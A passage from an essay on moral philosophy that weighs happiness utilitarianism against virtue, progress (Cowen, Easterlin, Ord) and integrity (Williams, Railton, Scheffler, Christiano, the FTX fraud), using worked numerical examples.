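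In five further studies published in 2017, Phillips, Knobe and other colleagues found the same effect of morality on judgments of happiness among academic researchers, including some who study happiness. The effect didn't seem to come from a belief that bad people must secretly feel worse, or from a wish to believe the world is just.

Happiness utilitarians can reply that these results are about the word "happiness", which they use only for how pleasant experiences feel. That is a fair reply, because a fact about a word can't show that virtue is good in itself. But the results do suggest some caution about the theory's appeal. Someone who agrees that the world should contain as much happiness as possible may be imagining people who are decent as well as cheerful, whereas under the theory a contented swindler makes the world just as good if his victims never suffer for it.

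## Progress as an objective

People could be cheerful and decent in a world where nothing ever got better. Its farmers might use the same ploughs for ten thousand years, and nobody might ever learn why the stars shine. People who think such a world lacks something may mean wealth, knowledge or moral improvement.

Growth in wealth and capability means people can make and do more than their grandparents could, but hardly anyone values this for its own sake. Antibiotics, for example, would be worth nothing on a planet without patients.

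Growth in knowledge and achievement is harder to treat as merely a means to happiness. A happiness utilitarian values the theory of relativity because satellite navigation depends on it and physicists enjoy it. If a society could forget the theory but keep the navigation and the enjoyment, a happiness utilitarian would see no loss, while a pluralist who values knowledge for its own sake would.

Moral improvement can increase both happiness and virtue. When a country abolishes slavery, the people it frees suffer less, and that gain in happiness alone would justify abolition. The citizens may also have become more just, which adds further value if Ross and Hurka are right that virtue is good in itself. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, finds substantive and formal difficulties in working out where the value of moral progress lies.

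Improvement might be good in itself, whatever level it reaches. Suppose three successive generations could have 2, 4 and 6 units of happiness, or 6, 4 and 2. Both total 12, so a happiness utilitarian is indifferent between them, while many people would prefer the rising sequence. But if a unit of improvement counts for more than a unit of happiness, then 1, 4 and 6 is better than 2, 4 and 6, because the climb is 5 instead of 4, even though the only change is that the first generation is worse off. It is more plausible that improvement matters because of what it leads to.

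### Mill's "progressive being"

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He based this on utility, which he thought settled all ethical questions, rather than on natural right. But he meant utility "in the largest sense", grounded on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". In the third chapter he argued that people who choose their own way of life have to observe, judge and decide, while those who let others choose for them need only an ape's power of imitation. He compared human nature to a tree that has to grow in its own way.

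A happiness utilitarian can accept all this as advice about how to increase happiness. Free people find out what suits them, others learn from their experiments, and those who develop their minds gain access to Mill's higher pleasures. On the other reading, Mill thinks developing one's powers is good in itself.

Saylor Academy's *Perfectionism in Mill's On Liberty* uses the second reading to explain why Mill forbids society to restrain people merely to increase utility, yet lets society decide by utility whether to restrain them once their conduct harms others. If what matters most is that people exercise their own judgment, an official who forces a man to stop drinking hasn't achieved it, because nobody can force him to decide wisely for himself. This explanation is incomplete, since a sober man may exercise more judgment over the next twenty years than a drunk one.

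### Perfectionism

Perfectionism is the view that a good life develops the capacities that are central to being human. Thomas Hurka defended it systematically in *Perfectionism* (1993). He picked out physical capacities, the capacity for knowledge and the capacity to form and carry out plans. He thought that everyone should try to develop these in all people, not only in themselves.

Suppose a drug would make a mathematician just as happy staring at the ceiling as proving theorems. A happiness utilitarian would object to her taking it only if somebody needed the theorems. A perfectionist, who values the development of human capacities, thinks she would be giving up the best part of her life. But if that development is the *only* good, her toothache matters only when it keeps her from working, which is very hard to believe. Perfectionism is more plausible as part of a pluralist theory that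 also counts happiness and suffering.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche held a harsher version. He wrote in an early essay that mankind's task is to produce great individuals. Hurka calls the corresponding rule "maximax", because it judges a society by its best members. If three people could reach excellence levels of either 9, 1 and 1 or 5 each, the equal outcome has the higher total, 15 to 11, but maximax ranks the unequal one higher because its best member reaches 9.

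The philosopher Andrew Huddleston reads Nietzsche as holding that people who help to make great culture possible also have worthwhile lives, so it is better to sweep Beethoven's floor than to live comfortably in a society that creates nothing. Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that a donor who accepted this view would search the world for undiscovered Beethovens and Einsteins, and would value health programmes mainly for the talent they saved. He finds the attack on hedonism compelling but rejects the view because it treats suffering as unimportant.

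Astral Codex Ten's *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers* describes a present-day relative called vitalism, which aims to maximise "life, glory and strength" instead of happiness. Its supporters complain that altruists waste resources on the sick, and they fear a future like the one in the film *WALL-E*, where robots look after obese and contented humans. The eradication of smallpox is a problem for this view, because it was both a programme for helping the sick and one of the greatest achievements of the twentieth century.

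### Cowen's argument for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a case for progress that doesn't depend on ranking goods in this way. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), which he summarises in Cato Unbound's *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), he argues that social philosophy should have only two fixed commitments, to sustainable economic growth and to absolute human rights. By growth he means growth in "Wealth Plus", which adds things like leisure and a clean environment to the goods and services that economists normally count. His argument, which Econlib's *How Important Is Economic Growth and Can We Do Much About It* divides in a similar way, runs roughly as follows:

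1. Greater wealth, in this broad sense, generally makes people happier and gives them more of the other things they value.
2. The welfare of future people counts as much as that of people alive now.
3. Small differences in the rate of growth become enormous over time.
4. So if one policy makes an economy grow faster for good, it will eventually be better on almost any way of adding up welfare, and nobody needs to settle which way is correct.

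Cowen compares growth to the Crusonia plant, the economist Frank Knight's imaginary plant that keeps growing by itself. *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, explains that its fruits add up to so much in the long run that small differences between other plants stop mattering.

The table shows average income over time in a country where it starts at $50,000. In the last column, people give up a tenth of their income at the start to move from 1% growth to 2%.

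| Year | 1% a year | 2% a year | 2% a year, after giving up a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| 25 | $64,000 | $82,000 | $74,000 |
| 50 | $82,000 | $135,000 | $121,000 |
| 100 | $135,000 | $362,000 | $326,000 |

From the eleventh year on, people have more than they would have had without the sacrifice, and after a century they have 2.4 times as much. Now suppose that faster growth requires no initial sacrifice but halves the share of income that goes to the poorest tenth. The poorest tenth start with half the income they would have had under slower growth, but after about 70 years they have more. From then on, someone who cares about total income and someone who cares only about the poorest can agree on the faster policy. An egalitarian who cares about the gap between rich and poor may still object.

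Cowen's argument works best for policies that permanently change the rate of growth. A policy that raises incomes by 5% once still leaves them only 5% higher a century later, so the usual disputes about who gains and who loses remain. Most of the poor people who lost half their income will also have died before the 70 years are up, and their great-grandchildren's gains don't compensate them.

Measuring Wealth Plus also requires deciding how much leisure is worth. If one policy gives 2% growth in income and less leisure, and another gives 1.8% and more leisure, the better policy depends on that value. The Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments* objects that Cowen expects everyone to agree on how to value leisure. It cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, under realistic conditions, no method can turn everyone's preferences into one consistent ranking without imposing somebody's. Cowen can answer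 that a large enough gap in growth makes the exact value of leisure unimportant, but that does not settle the many cases where the gap is small.

### Whether growth makes people happier

A happiness utilitarian values economic growth only as far as it makes people happier. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that growth may not make people happier. Richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but he found no lasting rise in average happiness as a country grew richer. One explanation is that people judge their income against other people's, so nobody feels better off when everyone's income rises together. Another is that people get used to what they have.

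Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, used surveys from many more countries and disagreed. They found that satisfaction rises with income to a similar degree whether one compares people within a country, rich countries with poor ones, or the same country over time. They found no income above which satisfaction stopped rising. Their evidence is weakest for the comparison over time, which matters most here, and they acknowledged substantial uncertainty about it.

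*Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers, 2010) used data from 140 countries and found that satisfaction follows the logarithm of income. A rise from $500 to $600 a year adds as much satisfaction as a rise from $50,000 to $60,000. This weakens Cowen's argument from compounding, because steady growth adds the same amount of satisfaction every year. After a century, a country growing at 2% has 2.7 times the income of one that started equally rich and grew at 1%, but its satisfaction has risen only twice as much.

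O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends Easterlin, a co-author. O'Connor thinks that many critics confuse the short run with the long run. People become less satisfied in a recession and recover with the economy, which produces a correlation even if growth has no lasting effect. The right test is whether happiness rises faster in countries that grow faster over at least ten years, and preferably longer. In a study of up to 123 countries, Easterlin and O'Connor found no meaningful relation. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. By their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point.

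Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *The Demise of the Easterlin Paradox*, reach the opposite conclusion using 118 series of surveys in 48 countries, each covering at least 20 years. They found a correlation of 0.28 between growth and the change in happiness, and each 1% of growth was associated with a gain of 0.0035 points. The table shows what these estimates imply for a country that grows one percentage point faster for a century. The estimate for Sacks and colleagues is based on their comparisons of people within a country, assuming a standard deviation of two points for answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

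| Estimate | Points gained in a century |
|---|---|
| O'Connor, largest estimate | about 1 |
| Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven | about 0.35 |
| Sacks and colleagues | about 0.4 to 0.6 |

Researchers who say the paradox is over report a smaller effect than the largest one its defenders report. Much of the dispute is about whether an effect of this size is large enough to count.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* uses the Easterlin paradox against Cowen's claim that faster long-run growth is enough for progress. A happiness utilitarian, however, has to multiply the effect on each person by the number of people. In a country of 100 million, one extra percentage point of growth for 40 years would produce 820 million point-years of satisfaction on O'Connor's largest estimate, and about 290 million on Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic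 Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* makes a similar calculation for a country the size of Ethiopia and concludes that even effects as small as Easterlin's become very large in total. These calculations assume that growth causes the extra satisfaction. O'Connor suspects that the cause is mostly full employment and social safety nets, which growth often accompanies.

The surveys may also hide an improvement. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that when life improves, people raise their idea of the best possible life, so a 7 comes to stand for a better life than before. They looked at American surveys that asked people to rate their lives now and as they were five years earlier. The average rating was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, but in 1964 people rated their lives of five years before at only 5.92, which is 0.66 below the 1959 average. Prati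 and Senik estimated from a separate survey that people remember their past ratings as 0.12 lower than they were. They attribute the remaining 0.54 to a shift in the scale, so the 1964 average would be about 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

They repeated this up to 2008 and found that Americans' wellbeing had roughly doubled if the whole scale had shifted upwards, and had grown about 2.5 times if only the top had moved. GDP per person almost tripled over the same period, while the uncorrected ratings showed no clear trend. The method can also reveal losses. Ukrainians reported the same satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figure fell by almost two points, which is much more plausible for a country at war.

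The American result is harder to accept in full. On the second assumption, the average American in 2008 stood at 17.2 on a scale where 10 had been the best life people in 1959 could imagine for themselves. Small errors also accumulate over the nine steps of the calculation. People who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it was, and Prati and Senik's correction for this, measured over two weeks, may be too small for five years. They report that wellbeing still rises clearly with a correction five times as large. But they accept that their data can't show whether people changed how they use the scale or became harder to satisfy, and only the first would mean that Americans became happier.

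### What it is worth to reach the future sooner

Even if growth makes people happier, faster progress isn't necessarily better. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents the future as a curve, v(t), whose height is the value of humanity at time t. For a happiness utilitarian, this value is total happiness minus total suffering at that moment. The value of the future is the area under the curve from now until humanity ends at time τ. Ord's method also works for knowledge or art, as long as their value comes in amounts that we can add up and assign to dates.

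Suppose that all kinds of progress move ahead by a small amount of time δt, so that humanity reaches every later stage that much sooner. It skips a stretch at about the present level, v₀. If the date of the end is fixed, perhaps by an asteroid, it gains an equal stretch at the final level, v_τ. The change in value is approximately

δV ≈ (v_τ − v₀) δt

If the end also comes sooner by δt, perhaps because progress leads to a weapon that destroys everyone, nothing replaces the skipped stretch, and

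δV ≈ −v₀ δt

The approximation is good if value changes slowly around the present and the end. Suppose humanity now produces 100 units of value a year and will produce 300 in its last year. Advancing progress by one year gains 200 units if the end date is fixed and loses 100 if the end also comes a year sooner. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

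The formula works well for a brief burst of growth. If a country grows at 2% instead of 1% for one year and then returns to 1%, it ends up about a year ahead of where it would have been. Cowen's century at 2% would put it 99 years ahead, which is too far for the approximation to be accurate, but the same question about the end date applies.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, or that advancing progress is bad. If p is the chance that the end would come sooner along with everything else, the expected gain for each year of advance is

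(1 − p) v_τ − v₀

With the figures above, this is positive as long as p is below two thirds. If the final year is worth 1,000 times as much as the present one, advancing progress is a bad bet only if p exceeds 99.9%. The loss Ord describes is at most a year of value at today's level for each year of advance, while the possible gain is much larger if the future is far better than the present.

Ord's analysis is more damaging to the idea that progress should come first. If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year gains 200 units however long humanity lasts. In a future averaging 200 units a year, lowering the risk of immediate extinction by one in 1,000 is worth 200 units if humanity lasts another 1,000 years, and 20,000 if it lasts another 100,000. Ord therefore suggests that people may have to favour particular kinds of progress, such as better institutions, and perhaps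 even delay some technology.

*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* appeals to an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. If the danger comes from the time humanity spends able to build terrible weapons but unable to defend against them, getting through that stage faster reduces the total risk. Ord accepts that an advance which skipped some of the risk could be good even if humanity causes its own end. But if each new invention brings its own danger, moving faster only brings the dangers closer together in time.

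### Sacrificing people to progress

The nineteenth-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen asked whether people alive in his day were to be caryatids, statues that hold up a floor on which others will one day dance. If progress is the final goal, every generation is a means to the next, and it is hard to see what limits the sacrifices people may have to make.

Happiness utilitarians face much the same objection. Suppose that happiness follows the logarithm of income, that the population stays constant, and that halving everyone's income for 25 years would make all later generations 1% richer. The gain would outweigh the loss after about 1,740 years, so a happiness utilitarian who counts future people equally must approve if humanity lasts longer than that. But treating progress as a final goal can justify something worse. Happiness utilitarians at least require that somebody eventually feels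 better, whereas someone who values only cultural greatness could approve of a monument even if its builders' suffering outweighed all the enjoyment it would ever give visitors.

Cowen's answer is that no realistic gain in growth justifies violating rights, according to Quillette's review, *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). The review criticizes the book for giving too little detail about what those rights are. The phrase "absolute human rights" doesn't make clear whether a tax that halves incomes for a generation would violate one. If it doesn't, the rights won't protect that generation.

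The rights also need a justification that growth can't provide. In Reason's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said that following common-sense morality more strictly would coincide with maximising growth. If the two always coincided, nobody would need rights to restrain growth. Where they conflict, Cowen sides with rights, so he must think that something other than wealth or happiness matters. *John Stuart Mill*, an essay on rival interpretations, describes a similar difficulty. The traditional complaint is that Mill combined a duty to produce the greatest good with rights that nobody may violate, and that these conflict when the greatest good requires sacrificing someone.

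Mill himself made an exception for the sake of progress. Just before the passage about "a progressive being", he wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims to improve them and succeeds. He worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

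## Integrity as an objection and as an objective

Rights like the ones Cowen defends limit what people may have to suffer for the sake of a better future. But a theory that judges acts only by their outcomes may also require a person to do something he finds abhorrent. The British philosopher Bernard Williams based an objection on this in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), a book he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Williams used "integrity" to mean wholeness, the unity between a person's deepest convictions and actions.

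### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

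Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers picked them at random, as a warning to people who protest against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

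Utilitarians tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought this was wrong for George but probably right for Jim, so the cases aren't simply counterexamples to utilitarianism. R. M. Hare read them that way, but Venkatesh notes in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* that Williams rejected this reading. Williams objected that utilitarians find both answers obvious and reach them without asking what it would mean for George or Jim, in particular, to do these things.

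### Responsibility for what other people do

The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Utilitarians judge an act by the state of the world that follows it, whether that state comes about through the agent's own acts or through someone else's.
2. So people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility.
3. What other people will do depends on their aims, so their aims help to determine what a utilitarian ought to do.
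4. A utilitarian must therefore be ready to give up any aim of his own whenever other people's aims change the sum.
5. Nobody can regard the commitments around which he has built his life in this way.
6. So nobody can accept utilitarianism and also have such commitments.

Suppose Pedro weren't there and Jim had to choose between shooting one captive and shooting all twenty. As Venkatesh points out, the utilitarian sum would be the same, apart from any difference in how guilty Jim and Pedro felt. Williams thinks this leaves out Pedro's own intentions. Jim's refusal would give Pedro an opportunity to kill, but it wouldn't make him do it. Williams concludes that there is a difference between Jim's killing someone and Pedro's killing people because of something Jim did, but not that Jim could call the killing none of his business.

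The argument applies to commitments, not to every wish. Williams accepts that people can reasonably weigh many of their aims against other people's. A person can be committed to a spouse, a cause, a career or even the pursuit of danger, and such commitments partly define who that person is. Venkatesh (2022), in *Against commitment*, distinguishes someone who enjoys the tune of an aria from an opera-lover, who studies the form, follows new productions and defends its value in argument.

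Williams agrees with Sidgwick and Crisp that people find happiness by caring about things other than happiness, so utilitarianism depends on people having commitments. But he argues that it also requires each person to act as a "channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best decision. He calls this an attack on the person's integrity "in the most literal sense".

### Counting George's distress

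A utilitarian may answer that the sum of happiness already includes George's commitment, because betraying it would make him miserable, and that he should refuse the job if he would be miserable enough. This answer doesn't help Jim much, because his distress counts for very little against nineteen lives.

Williams replies that George's distress expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and so differs from a merely unpleasant experience like a headache. If the rest of the sum shows that he ought to take the job, then by utilitarian standards this belief is false and the distress is irrational. A utilitarian might still count it, since it hurts whether or not it is rational, and a happiness utilitarian has to. But then other irrational feelings count too. Suppose a town of a million people expels a minority of 1,000, and each of the 1,000 loses 50 units of happiness. If the minority's presence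 caused each of the others 0.1 units of discomfort, their relief comes to nearly 100,000 units, against a loss of 50,000. Williams thinks a utilitarian should find this embarrassing and should ignore such irrational feelings. But that would mean ignoring George's distress too.

### Promoting integrity and honouring it

Adding integrity to the utilitarian sum as one more good, as pluralists do with knowledge and friendship, would not help George. Suppose that if he refuses the job, the laboratory will pressure two young chemists who share his convictions and are too poor to say no. The sum could then still favour his taking the job, because two people's integrity would count for more than his.

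| | George | Two young chemists | People who keep their integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| George takes the job | betrays his convictions | keep theirs | 2 |
| George refuses | keeps his convictions | betray theirs | 1 |

Someone who wants as much integrity in the world as possible must tell George to betray his convictions so that the other two can keep theirs. Williams objected to the same demand when it was made for the sake of happiness. Giving integrity more weight doesn't help, because George's integrity and theirs would both count for more, and the two would still outweigh him.

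Philip Pettit calls this the difference between promoting a value and honouring it. Someone who promotes honesty tries to make the world contain as much of it as possible, and will tell one lie to prevent two others, while someone who honours honesty doesn't lie. Williams uses the example of promises. A person can believe the world is better when more people keep their promises, and still think a man should keep his own promise when doing so will lead several others to break theirs.

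To Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, it seemed irrational to forbid one betrayal of one's convictions that would prevent two, if such betrayals are so bad. A defender of integrity can answer that the rule was never based on the badness of betrayals. George's reason not to build weapons is what they do to people, and that he would be the one building them. Scheffler's puzzle is a problem for anyone who starts by ranking outcomes, and Williams doesn't start there. Williams still thinks outcomes matter. He says that rejecting consequentialism only requires holding that the right act sometimes leads to a worse outcome than another act would have, so he can consistently conclude that Jim should probably shoot.

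Integrity doesn't work well as a personal goal either. If George refused the job to keep his integrity, he would be thinking about himself when he ought to be thinking about people choking on gas. In a later essay, "Utilitarianism and Moral Self-indulgence", Williams denied that integrity is a motive and argued that people show it by acting on whatever they care about most.

Integrity can't by itself show that an act is right, since a devoted terrorist may have as much of it as George. Williams's objection is about the person who acts, while Rawls's complaint about the separateness of persons is about the people who bear the losses. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what Williams's argument is. The familiar interpretation is that utilitarianism unfairly cuts people off from their deepest desires. *The Meaning of Integrity*, a recent thesis, offers a new interpretation in its place.

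### Railton's husband

Peter Railton replied in 1984 that a utilitarian doesn't need to think like one all the time. His example is Juan, whose wife Linda works in another city. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip to see her. He could have given the fare to a charity to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan goes because he loves Linda, without working out whether the trip does the most good. But he would change his way of life if he came to believe it wasn't good for the world.

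Suppose each trip produces 10 units of happiness and the donation would have produced 60. Over twenty trips, Juan's visits produce 1,000 fewer units than the donations would have. But suppose only a man much less devoted to his wife would have sent the money, and that such a man would lose the marriage, along with the energy it gives Juan to help other people. If this loss came to 1,500 units, the world would still be 500 units better off with the devoted Juan. Railton accepts that Juan may be doing the wrong thing each time he buys a ticket, although he has the character he ought to have.

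This is a good reply to the charge that utilitarians must always be calculating. It less clearly answers step 5 of the objection, because Juan's devotion still depends on its being good for the world. Railton's defenders can say that all decent love has conditions, since most husbands would leave a wife who turned out to be a murderer. But that condition concerns something terrible about the wife. Juan would have to change his life even if Linda had done nothing wrong, because another way of living would produce more happiness for strangers.

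### Scheffler's multiple

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Scheffler proposed that people may give their own concerns more weight than anyone else's, up to a fixed multiple. Suppose the multiple is 5, and that if George took the job, he would lose 20 units of happiness and everyone else would gain a combined 70. The total would rise by 50, so a happiness utilitarian says he must take it. On Scheffler's view, George may count his own loss as 100, which is more than 70, so he may refuse. If the others stood to gain 150, he would have to accept.

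In *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality*, Rajczi (2009) uses the term "Integrity Explanation" for the general idea that we don't have to do as much good as possible, because morality must leave room for our own projects.

Shelly Kagan objected that the multiple permits too much. If Ben can gain 20 units by stealing from people who will lose 70 between them, the figures are the same as George's, so Ben may steal. Scheffler would need a separate rule against harming people to prevent this, but he doubted that anyone could justify one.

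The proposal also doesn't fit George very well. It permits him to refuse the job, whereas Williams thought that taking it would be wrong. It treats his refusal as a concern for his own interests, when he refuses because of what the weapons would do to other people. And it still counts his commitment as one item in a sum, only with five times the weight.

### Whether the world is to blame

Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2000 that the conflict between utilitarianism and integrity comes from the state of the world, not from the theory. She says any plausible moral theory requires people to set aside their projects when they can help someone nearby who is in serious danger. Because some people's lives are always at risk and people in rich countries can always help them, the world is in "a constant emergency situation". She adds that integrity depends partly on being right about oneself, so someone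 who thinks of himself as decent while ignoring deaths he could easily prevent has built his life on a mistake. If governments met everyone's basic needs, utilitarians would seldom have to give up what they care about.

Ashford is probably right that much of the conflict would disappear in a fairer world, but some would remain. Suppose a violinist in such a world could make a million people happier by 0.02 units each by giving up music to design better train timetables. If she and her audience would lose less than 20,000 units in total, happiness utilitarians say she must do it. Ashford's argument shows that morality can require sacrifices in emergencies, but utilitarians also require them in cases like this, where nobody is in danger.

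Venkatesh thinks that Ashford answers a different objection, that utilitarianism asks too much. As he reads Williams, the problem is how a utilitarian regards his projects, even if he never has to give one up. A committed person, in Williams's sense, doesn't treat giving up the commitment as one of his options. He may do it under extreme pressure, but he will find it unsettling even to think about. Venkatesh agrees that utilitarians can't have commitments of this kind and argues that nobody else should either. He relies on three principles that many non-utilitarians accept:

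- **Rescue.** Anyone who can save people nearby from serious and urgent danger should consider doing so, even if it means missing an interview for the job of their dreams.
- **Non-instrumentalisation.** Anyone who uses other people's work or abilities for a project should sometimes be prepared to give up the project for their sake.
- **Responsibility for injustice.** People whose actions contribute to unjust social structures should work to change them. Venkatesh takes this from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose main example is the treatment of workers in the global clothing industry.

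Venkatesh argues that these principles apply to nearly everyone because all projects depend on other people. A birdwatcher needs a coat and binoculars that strangers made, and a society that recognises birdwatching as a hobby. Someone who loves fashion and campaigns for fair treatment of garment workers has to accept that the campaign's success might end fashion as she knows it.

Venkatesh concedes that a person who sees his projects as dispensable may feel cut off from them. But he argues, following Railton, that someone who refuses to question his projects is cut off from other people. And since other people make the projects possible and give them much of their point, such a person will fail to understand the projects too.

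This is a strong argument against refusing ever to reconsider a commitment, but Venkatesh's principles are much less demanding than utilitarianism. The violinist can accept all three and leave a concert to save a dying stranger, but none of them requires her to give up music to improve a timetable. Venkatesh considers the reply that a commitment need only rule out giving up a project *for utilitarian reasons*. He answers that this would turn the objection into the more general complaint that utilitarians have the wrong account of moral reasons. Perhaps it would, but George could still make that complaint. He might consider taking the job for his children's sake without thinking that a large enough gain in happiness would outweigh his horror of chemical weapons.

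### Being predictably trustworthy

In everyday speech, people of integrity are honest and keep their promises even when nobody is watching. Utilitarians seem to have trouble with this kind of integrity too. *Taking integrity literally* says that simple reasoning about consequences often seems to imply that we should trick people for the greater good.

The usual reply is that tricks do harm that a simple calculation leaves out. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* applies this to the surgeon who kills a patient for the organs. A consequentialist who counts only the lives saved is "naive", because the murder would also destroy people's trust in doctors. But this reply depends on the chance that people will find out.

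The computer scientist Paul Christiano tried to close this gap. In *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, Christiano (2013) described a theory that recommends whatever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. Such a theory can't recommend betraying a friend's confidence, since the friend would never have confided in someone whose theory recommended it. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) turned this into a working rule. He picks the act with the best consequences, but judges each act as if choosing it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it.

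Suppose Ann has told Ben a secret. Passing it on would produce 10 units of happiness, but there is a 5% chance that Ann will find out and lose 40. The expected gain is 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8, so an ordinary utilitarian would pass it on. Under Christiano's rule, Ben imagines that Ann knew all along what he would do. She would then never have told him. If losing the chance to confide would have made her 40 units less happy, the result is 10 − 40 = −30, so Ben keeps the secret.

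Ben's choice can't change what Ann believed last week, but Christiano gives several reasons for acting as if it could. Ann's opinion of Ben comes entirely from her experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, her reasoning about what he would do, and her impression of his character. Being the sort of person who betrays secrets affects all of these. Christiano also thinks that people react more strongly to betrayals they were unlikely to discover. If Ben would lose 40 units of goodwill from a betrayal with a 50% chance of discovery, and 400 from one with a 5% chance, his expected loss is 20 either way.

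One commenter on the post doubted that people's emotions follow this pattern. Another thought an ideal utilitarian would simply do whatever had the best results, including the effects on other people's trust. Christiano answered with "Parfit's hitchhiker", in which a man is dying in the desert and a driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if he expects to be paid on arrival. Once they reach town, the man has nothing to gain by paying. If the man decides only by future results, the driver sees this and leaves him to die. So even someone who cares only about results has reason to become a person who doesn't always decide by them.

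Some of Christiano's reasons depend on a disputed view of rational choice. Most people assume that a decision should depend only on what it will cause. On the view he prefers, the man should pay even after he is safe, because being someone who pays saved him. Someone who rejects this view can still accept Christiano's arguments from reputation, but those arguments are weakest when a betrayal would be easiest to hide.

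Christiano's rule isn't absolute. He would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret, and he treats a promise as one consideration among others. He says the people he knows who take promises most seriously rarely make them.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because it couldn't return its customers' money. It had secretly passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda Research, the trading firm of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and was one of the largest donors to effective altruism. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. At the trial Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted within utilitarianism, and that he thought the only rule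 that mattered was to maximise utility.

This doesn't prove that utilitarian reasoning caused the fraud. In messages to a journalist shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, and plenty of people commit fraud without any moral theory. But the case made a familiar worry concrete. Suppose a trader could use his customers' deposits without their knowledge. There is a 90% chance that this will succeed and pay for charity worth 100 units of happiness, and a 10% chance that it will fail and cost the customers 500. The expected gain is

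0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = +40

A utilitarian can reply that this is naive, because failure would also discredit the charities and make people less willing to trust one another. If that adds another 1,000 to the harm from failure, the expected result is −60. But if the trader thinks the chance of failure is only 2%, the expected result is +68, and he should go ahead. People who want to take such a risk tend to underestimate it, so a utilitarian has good reason to follow a fixed rule against fraud rather than trust his own estimates. Christiano's rule gives the same answer without an estimate, because customers who knew what the trader would do with their money would never have deposited it.

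Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argues that effective altruism doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism, because people can try to do as much good as possible within moral limits on harming others. That is a fair defence of the movement, but it doesn't help happiness utilitarians, who accept no such limits and can condemn the fraud only because of its consequences.

### Integrity or its usefulness

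Three months before FTX collapsed, *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* pointed out that people more readily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect their reputation. They also trust an organisation more if it avoids bad behaviour because it is wrong than if it does so for good publicity. The essay considers whether Christiano's rule already solves this problem of trust, but suggests that people may be just as wary of someone who values integrity only for its results.

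If this is right, a person who is honest only because honesty is useful won't get the full benefits of honesty. To get them, a utilitarian has to become someone who hates lying, and such a person will tell the truth even when a lie would do more good. Like Juan, he will have the best character for a utilitarian to have, but will sometimes do what utilitarians call wrong.

In a case Smart discussed, a man dying on a desert island asks his only companion to give his gold to a jockey club, and the companion promises to do so. When a ship rescues the companion, he gives the gold to a hospital that badly needs it. Nobody else will ever know about the promise. Smart, a utilitarian, thought this was right. Under Christiano's rule the companion should probably keep the promise, because the dying man wouldn't have entrusted the gold to someone he knew would give it to a hospital. The rule therefore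 supports keeping the promise where ordinary calculation doesn't, but the companion's reason for keeping his word is still that being the kind of person who does so has better consequences overall. Someone who honours promises would say that he owes it to the dead man.

Trustworthiness also differs from integrity as Williams understood it. If George took the job, promised to work hard on the weapons and did so, his employers could rely on him, but he would have betrayed what he most believed in. If he secretly slowed the research down, he would act on his convictions but deceive his employers.

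Christiano came to doubt that usefulness is the main reason for integrity. Six years after writing *Integrity for consequentialists*, he commented that he still endorsed his rule and found some of the arguments from consequences stronger than before. But he had become more sympathetic to other moral intuitions, and he thought his attempts to justify them all by their consequences had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error".
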